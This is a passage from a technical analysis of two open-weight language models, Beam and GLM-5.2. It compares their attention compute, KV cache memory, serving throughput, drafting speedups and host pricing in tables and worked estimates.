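The first row covers the kind of task Reflection made its claim about, and there the published estimate understates Beam's advantage. Attention adds about 4 percent to Beam's compute and more than a quarter to GLM-5.2's. With attention included, GLM-5.2 would have to write only about 1.4 times as many tokens as Beam to use three times the compute, instead of 1.7, and about 1.9 times as many to use four times the compute, instead of 2.3. So Beam could still use three times less compute on short reasoning questions even if GLM-5.2's answers are shorter than Reflection's formula requires.

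The third row uses the typical turn that Zhu and colleagues measured in real coding sessions. Attention barely changes the ratio in this row, because at about 120,000 tokens the two models' attention compute is in nearly the same ratio as the rest of their compute. Reflection's formula omits both the prompt and attention, and for most agent work, then, the prompt is the more important omission.

Attention removes much of Beam's advantage only in the last two rows, where the context is several times longer than in that typical turn. An agent that works through a whole codebase without clearing its history could reach such lengths. Prompt caching doesn't remove this computation, because every new token must still attend to the cached ones. With 900,000 tokens in the cache, Beam uses about 200 billion FLOPs on attention for each new token, more than four times what it uses on its parameters.

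### The KV cache

The two models also differ in how much memory they need for earlier tokens. Raschka's gallery lists the KV cache as 208 KiB per token for Beam and 93 KiB for GLM-5.2, but these figures can easily mislead readers into thinking that Beam needs more than twice as much memory.

Beam would need 208 KiB per token if all 52 layers kept every token. For each token, a layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, or 4 KiB. The local layers use only the most recent 512 tokens, so a server can delete their older entries. Only the nine global layers must keep every token, which takes 36 KiB per token. The local layers add a fixed 90 megabytes in total.

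| Context | Beam, old local entries deleted | Beam, everything kept | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.4 GB | 1.7 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.8 GB | 27 GB | 12 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 37 GB | 213 GB | 95 GB |

With suitable server software, Beam therefore needs about 40 percent of GLM-5.2's cache memory at long context, which lets a server serve more users at once. With software that treats all layers alike, it needs more than twice as much. Storing each cached number in one byte instead of two would halve every figure in the table.

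IndexShare removes most of the arithmetic at one million tokens but saves little of this memory. GLM-5.2's cache consists mostly of the compressed keys and values, which all 78 layers still need, so removing the indexer's own keys from three layers out of four shrinks the cache by only about 14 percent.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs much less cache memory than either Beam or GLM-5.2. By Raschka's figures, its cache grows by about 3 KiB per token, so a million tokens would take roughly 3 GB, less than a tenth of what Beam needs.

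#### Storing less but reading more

Beam stores less than GLM-5.2 but reads more for each token it writes. Its global layers each read the keys and values of the entire text, a total of 37 GB when the text is one million tokens long. At that length, GLM-5.2 reads the indexer's small keys for the whole text, about 5 GB, and the full entries for only 2,048 tokens per layer, another 0.2 GB. Beam therefore reads seven times as much. At 128,000 tokens it reads six times as much, 4.8 GB compared with 0.8 GB.

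Reading the cache could matter more than the FLOPs, because decoding speed depends mostly on how fast chips read memory. On hardware that reads 8 terabytes per second, fetching the cache at one million tokens would take at least 4.6 milliseconds per generated token for Beam and 0.7 for GLM-5.2. Decoding for many users at once doesn't reduce this time, because each user has a separate cache. Beam may therefore become slower than GLM-5.2 at a context length well below the one where they need equal compute. GLM-5.2 loses some of its speed advantage because the tokens it selects are scattered through memory, and chips read scattered data less efficiently than contiguous data.

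### Measured speed

Measurements of GLM-5.2 show that speed depends only loosely on FLOP count. vLLM is open-source software for running language models, and its *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes serving GLM-5.2 on 24 Nvidia B300 GPUs with inputs of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the start, the model averaged nearly 40 milliseconds per output token with 16,000-token inputs, about twice the engineers' limit. They cut the time to 17 milliseconds on the same hardware.

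That gain of more than two times came from running the same model differently, and it is larger than Beam's per-token advantage at any length in the tables above. The engineers also did not choose the setup with the highest total output, because they wanted each user to get a steady response. The result of a test of Beam against GLM-5.2 could easily depend on which model's engineers had spent longer on tuning.

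vLLM also describes a cost of long prompts that no per-task calculation captures. When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, the server mixes pieces of new prompts into the batches of tokens it is writing for other users. A long prompt then slows down everyone else's answers. Beam should cause shorter delays of this kind, since it needs about half as much arithmetic as GLM-5.2 to read 128,000 tokens. At one million tokens, the difference would be slight.

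To compare the two models' speed, someone would have to run both on the same hardware and report times at several context lengths. The most informative lengths would be above 100,000 tokens, where Beam still uses fewer FLOPs but GLM-5.2 generates much less memory traffic.

### Quality at long context

The comparison at long context assumes that both models can use a long text well, not just accept one. Z.ai calls GLM-5.2's million-token context "solid", but Z.ai makes the model. The models' similar coding and reasoning scores don't show how well they use long texts, because a model can do well on those tests without handling anything near a million tokens.

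At one million tokens, GLM-5.2's attention reads about 0.2 percent of the text in any one layer. That is plenty for finding where a function is defined, but it may be too little for a question whose answer depends on thousands of scattered passages, such as which of a program's modules handle errors inconsistently. The model makes a new selection for every token and in every group of layers, so it can cover much more of the text over a long answer, but the indexer has to select the right passages each time. Z.ai introduced the shared indexers while training on sequences of 128,000 tokens, an eighth of the maximum length.

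Beam's global layers can't miss a passage in that way because they attend to every earlier token. But there are only nine of them, and information from more than 512 tokens back can reach a token only through these layers or through earlier tokens that have already picked it up. Local attention and shared keys and values can both make it harder for a model to learn to use long texts, especially together, and the damage may not show up on short texts.

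A difference in quality between the models could change the compute comparison as much as attention compute does. If an agent fails to retrieve a constraint from the start of a 500,000-token session, it may have to search for it again or redo its work, and each new token at that length takes Beam over three times as much compute as one at the beginning.

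## What does it cost to serve each model?

On a busy server handling short text, generating a token with Beam should cost a little over half as much as with GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 also uses twice as many tokens per answer, Beam's answer costs less than a third as much. The published estimate therefore gives roughly the right saving on reasoning questions, even though arithmetic is a small part of what hosts pay for. Customers' savings may be quite different. Reflection had set no price for Beam when it released the weights, and rates for GLM-5.2 vary so much between hosts that the choice of host can affect the price more than the choice of model.

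### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Hosts pay for GPUs by the hour, so the cost of a token depends on how long the GPUs take to generate it. During decode, they spend most of that time fetching parameters from memory. For example, suppose a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs runs Beam with 8-bit parameters, and 128 users are waiting for their next token. Each GPU can read roughly 8 terabytes and perform 4 quadrillion FLOPs per second. Fetching the parameters takes 7.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for all 128 tokens takes 0.2 milliseconds, so halving the arithmetic would save almost no time. The arithmetic would take as long as the fetching only with more than 5,000 users waiting.

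For a single user, the server fetches only the 23 billion active parameters. Other users' tokens go to other experts, so a larger batch needs more of the model. If routers picked eight of 256 experts at random, a batch would use this many in each layer:

experts used ≈ 256 × (1 − (31/32)^users)

The table assumes that GLM-5.2 also uses eight of 256 experts. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* describes the same arrangement in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

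| Users in the batch | Experts used per layer | Beam, GB fetched | GLM-5.2, GB fetched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 23 | 40 | 1.71 |
| 8 | 57 | 119 | 182 | 1.54 |
| 32 | 163 | 323 | 486 | 1.51 |
| 128 | 252 | 493 | 740 | 1.50 |

With 128 users, the server reads nearly the whole model from memory on every pass, so memory traffic scales with total rather than active parameters. This changes the comparison only slightly, because GLM-5.2 has 1.7 times as many active parameters as Beam and 1.5 times as many in total.

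The table also shows why hosts process many users together. Serving 128 users requires fetching 21 times as much data from memory as serving one, but produces 128 times as many tokens, so the data fetched per token falls to about a sixth.

### The hardware each model needs

At 16 bits per parameter, Beam's weights take up 1.0 TB and GLM-5.2's take up 1.5 TB, which matches the 1.51 TB download that Willison reported. Using 8 bits halves both figures. Beam's quantized releases include a 4-bit version, which needs about 0.28 TB if it also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, as 4-bit formats usually do.

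A server with eight B200s has 1.43 TB of GPU memory, according to Vultr, a cloud company. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 GB, and vLLM (2026) notes that two are enough for the 4-bit weights of DeepSeek's large models. Hosts usually split a model across two, four or eight GPUs, so the table uses the smallest of those numbers that leaves at least a tenth of the memory free.

| Bits per parameter | Beam's weights | GLM-5.2's weights | B200s for Beam | B200s for GLM-5.2 | B300s for Beam | B300s for GLM-5.2 |
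|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 TB | 1.51 TB | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.50 TB | 0.75 TB | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.28 TB | 0.42 TB | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

GLM-5.2 usually needs twice as many GPUs as Beam, even though its weights are only 1.5 times as large. This matters most to a company that runs its own model and has too few users to fill a server. Morph's *Baseten Pricing* (2026) lists a B200 GPU at $9.98 an hour from Baseten, a company that hosts models. At that price, running the 8-bit versions around the clock would cost about $29,000 a month for Beam and $58,000 for GLM-5.2, however many tokens either model generates.

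Fewer bits also make a server faster. Vultr got about 124,000 tokens per second from eight 4-bit copies of a model on one server, 1.65 times the 75,000 it got from four 8-bit copies. Beam's 4-bit release doesn't give it this advantage over GLM-5.2, because some hosts already run GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. Either model may lose some quality at 4 bits, so a fair test would also compare their scores at that precision.

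The French model guide Quelle IA lists a Mac with 512 GB of memory as hardware for one person running Beam at home. Beam's 4-bit version would fit comfortably. GLM-5.2 would also fit, with less than 100 GB to spare.

### What a full server can produce

A server can't keep adding users, because each one's KV cache takes up memory and the server has to read from it for every new token. With 8-bit weights, the eight B200s have about 930 GB left after loading Beam and 680 GB after loading GLM-5.2. Beam also stores less per user, though it reads more of what it stores. The next table shows the case where users' caches fill the remaining memory, counting only the time the GPUs spend reading memory.

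| Context per user | Users, Beam | Users, GLM-5.2 | Tokens per second, Beam | Tokens per second, GLM-5.2 | Beam's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2,400 | 890 | 108,000 | 60,000 | 1.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 193 | 55 | 8,600 | 5,200 | 1.6 |
| 1 million tokens | 25 | 7 | 1,300 | 2,200 | 0.6 |

Beam's advantage at the first two context lengths is close to its advantage in arithmetic per token, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the serving advantage comes from lighter weights and room for more users. At one million tokens, Beam's cache reading outweighs both of these benefits, and GLM-5.2 produces more tokens than Beam while serving a quarter as many users.

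Beam's figures depend on software that deletes old cache entries in the model's local layers. If the software keeps them, only about 550 users fit at 8,000 tokens, and Beam's total drops to 49,000 tokens per second, below GLM-5.2's. A host that sets up Beam badly could therefore lose the whole advantage. Deutscher reported that Reflection released ready-made configurations for several popular serving engines, the programs that run models on GPUs.

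Filling a server with users lowers the cost per token but slows each user's output. On a full server at 8,000 tokens of context, each Beam user would get 45 tokens per second and each GLM-5.2 user would get 67. A host that promises faster answers has to serve fewer users at once, so it spreads the same rent over fewer tokens.

#### Idle capacity

At Baseten's rates, the eight GPUs cost $80 an hour. A full server at 8,000 tokens of context could generate a million tokens for about 21 cents with Beam and 37 cents with GLM-5.2. If it generated a tenth as many tokens per hour, a million would cost $2.10 with Beam and $3.70 with GLM-5.2. A developer who rented the server as its only user and got 100 tokens per second would pay about $220 per million.

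Low usage could easily cancel out the savings from Beam's technical advantage. GLM-5.2 had been on the market for months when Beam arrived, and a host with plenty of GLM-5.2 traffic could serve that model more cheaply than a host running Beam on underused servers.

#### Communication and software

Real servers produce less than these ceilings, partly because the GPUs must exchange results. Helix compares two ways to split a model. In one, every GPU holds a slice of every layer, so all of them work on each token but must combine their results at each layer. In the other, each GPU holds a group of layers and passes its output to the next GPU, which requires less communication but left about six of eight GPUs idle at any moment in Helix's example. With the first method, GLM-5.2 needs about 1.5 times as many exchanges per token as Beam, because it has 78 layers and Beam has 52.

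Large hosts often run prefill and decode on separate GPUs so that long prompts don't delay other users' answers. Nvidia publishes setups for DeepSeek-V4-Flash that range from four GPUs doing both jobs to 28 GPUs split into prefill and decode groups. In a split setup, the prefill group has to send each user's cache to the decode group. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is about 5 GB for Beam and 12 GB for GLM-5.2, so Beam puts less load on the network.

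Software quality can matter more than any of this. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* compared two DeepSeek models of the same size on the same kind of GPU. The older one, R1, processed prompts at 22,476 tokens per second per GPU. V3.2, which uses sparse attention with an indexer as GLM-5.2 does, processed them at 7,360. Sparse attention saves little on short prompts, but the threefold slowdown is far more than the indexer's arithmetic can explain, so a FLOP count would not have predicted it. The engineers said their software for V3.2 still had much room for improvement. The tests date from February, so the software may have improved since.

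### Drafting several tokens at once

A draft model saves time by guessing several tokens, which the large model then checks while reading its parameters only once. Rejected guesses add arithmetic, so FLOPs rise while the cost of serving falls.

Beam's drafter, DFlash2, belongs to a family of drafters that predict a whole block of tokens in one step. GLM-5.2 uses multi-token prediction, in which a small extra part of the model predicts upcoming tokens, usually one after another. Predicting a block at once takes less time, so a server can use longer drafts. Drafting only one token ahead can at most double a model's speed.

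Nvidia reports up to 5.8 times the throughput with DFlash on Google's Gemma 4 31B. Beam probably won't gain as much, because Gemma uses all its parameters for every token, while Beam is a mixture of experts. By the formula above, when Beam checks six tokens for a single user, they could go to as many as 44 different experts per layer instead of eight. The server would then fetch four times as many parameters, so if it kept five of the six tokens, it would run only a quarter faster.

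In practice the gain is larger, presumably because neighbouring tokens tend to share experts. A user test on Nvidia's developer forum, *GLM-5.3-Flash + DFlash2 on SGLang*, tried the method on a smaller mixture-of-experts model from Z.ai. On code, speed only doubled, from 14.7 to 29.4 tokens per second, even though the model accepted five or six tokens of each six-token block. On prose, it rose to 23.4. Another user's test, *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, got from 22 to 67 tokens per second depending on the task. Code has more predictable stretches than prose, so Beam's drafter should help most with the coding tasks Reflection built it for.

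On a busy server, the batch already uses most experts, so checking drafted tokens requires fetching few extra expert weights. Drafting also lets the server read each user's cache once for several tokens. This should help Beam more than GLM-5.2 at long context, where cache reading is Beam's main disadvantage.

Drafting isn't a lasting advantage for either model. The forum test shows that DFlash2 works with a model from Z.ai's family. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so anyone could train such a drafter for it.

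### What hosts charge

Marshall reported on 16 October that Reflection was still deciding what to charge for Beam. Reflection's own hosted service was free during a public beta, and partners such as Baseten were to set their own prices. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.2, $0.26 for cached input, and $4.40 for output, according to Artificial Analysis. In July, Baseten charged the same rates as Z.ai for GLM-5.2's input and output. It also discounts cached input automatically.

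Prices for similar models give a rough idea of what Beam might cost. The prices for Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra come from LLM Reference's *Baseten API Models*, and those for GLM-5.3-Flash come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

| Model | Active parameters | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output price per billion active parameters |
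|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | $1.40 | $4.40 | 11 cents |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | $1.25 | $4.25 | 10 cents |
| Inkling | 41 billion | $1.00 | $4.05 | 10 cents |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | $0.60 | $2.40 | 4 cents |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | $0.15 | $0.50 | 3 cents |

If hosts priced Beam's output at these rates per active parameter, a million tokens would cost between $0.64 and $2.53. That fourfold range is wider than the saving Reflection claims. Nemotron has the most active parameters in the table but costs just over half as much as GLM-5.2.

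Prices for GLM-5.2 vary even more. *GLM 5.2 API Pricing & Speed*, a price tracker that covered 36 providers on 29 October, lists best prices of $0.006 for input and $1.50 for output, but the offer with that input price, from the host Wafer, costs $7.00 for output. Cloudflare charges $0.19 for input and $8.00 for output. Someone who compares only input or only output prices could easily pick the wrong host.

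### The cost of a question and a coding session

Suppose both models answer a 200-token physics question, Beam in 10,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 in 20,000. The coding session is based on the average session in the data from Zhu and colleagues, which has 12.3 million cached input tokens, 550,000 new input tokens and 44,000 output tokens. Suppose again that Beam writes half as many output tokens as GLM-5.2.

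| Model and prices | Physics question | Coding session |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, at Z.ai's prices | 8.8 cents | $4.17 |
| GLM-5.2, at Wafer's prices | 14.0 cents | $0.37 |
| Beam, if it had Z.ai's token prices | 4.4 cents | $4.07 |
| Beam, if every token cost 1.74 times less | 2.5 cents | $2.34 |

At equal token prices, Beam's shorter output halves the bill for the question but saves only 2 percent on the coding session. Output makes up less than 5 percent of GLM-5.2's bill for the session, and cached input makes up 77 percent, because the host charges for the entire history again on every turn. Shorter output also adds less to that history, which could raise the saving to about 14 percent if the agent keeps all of its output.

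For coding agents, Beam's price for cached input will matter far more than its price for output. A host could set the cached-input price low because Beam needs about 40 percent as much cache memory per token as GLM-5.2 at long context. But Beam also reads more of its cache than GLM-5.2 does for each token it generates, and a host may want its prices to cover the extra reads.

Running GLM-5.2 for the coding session costs one-eleventh as much at Wafer's prices as at Z.ai's, but running it for the physics question costs 1.6 times as much. Beam could therefore use much less compute than GLM-5.2 and still cost more for a customer who chooses the cheapest GLM-5.2 provider for their workload.

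#### Measured cost and speed

In June, Artificial Analysis measured GLM-5.2's cost at about $0.46 per task on version 4.1 of its index. The 43,000 output tokens per task cost about $0.19 at Z.ai's price, which leaves about $0.27 for input. A model that produced half as many output tokens at the same prices would therefore cost about a fifth less per task.

The full run cost $867.88 and produced 140 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Output makes up 71 percent of that cost, compared with 41 percent of the cost per task, probably because the cost per task is a weighted average that gives long agent tasks, which have large inputs, more influence than their number alone would. Halving the output would cut the cost of the full run by about 35 percent.

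Z.ai's later models show that token prices are a poor guide to the cost per task. GLM-5.3 has the same token prices as GLM-5.2 but costs $0.68 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.09 per task and scores 57 on version 4.1.1 of the index, compared with GLM-5.2's 51 on the slightly older version 4.1. Beam has more active parameters than GLM-5.3-Flash and probably scores lower, so it would need a very low price to compete on cost.

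Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0.2 of the index on 24 November. A cost per task for Beam on that version wouldn't be comparable with GLM-5.2's $0.46.

Artificial Analysis measured GLM-5.2 at 112 tokens per second in June, and the price tracker lists about 160 for Wafer and Cloudflare in October. At 112, a 20,000-token answer takes three minutes. If Beam needed only 10,000 tokens, it would finish in a minute and a half at the same speed, and slightly sooner than GLM-5.2 even at 60 tokens per second. A host could therefore run Beam in larger, cheaper batches without making customers wait longer.

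### Price is not cost

A host's price also includes its margin. *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* (Alderson, 2026) estimates that when OpenAI or Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens, about 90 percent is gross margin over the cost of compute. Alderson calls this napkin maths, and leaked OpenAI financials suggest a margin of about 60 percent for the whole company, after other expenses such as support. Hosts of open-weight models have lower margins because anyone with enough GPUs can offer the same model. Sacra's *Together AI pressures Baseten Model APIs* puts the gross margin of one such host, Together AI, at about 45 percent.

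If Z.ai had a 45 percent margin on GLM-5.2's output, a million output tokens would cost it $2.42 to serve. That is more than six times the 37 cents calculated above for a full server. The gap suggests how much idle time, faster service and imperfect software can add to the cost. But Z.ai may have a much higher margin and much lower costs.

Hosts can also charge less for tokens than they cost to process. At the speed vLLM measured for R1, processing a million input tokens on a GPU rented for $10 an hour costs about 12 cents. Wafer charges 0.6 cents for the same number with GLM-5.2, a slightly larger model. Unless Wafer's costs are far lower, it is losing money on input and trying to recover it through an output price well above Z.ai's. Reflection's free beta is more clearly subsidized, and Beam's eventual price may depend as much on how badly Reflection wants developers to switch as on how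 many FLOPs Beam saves.
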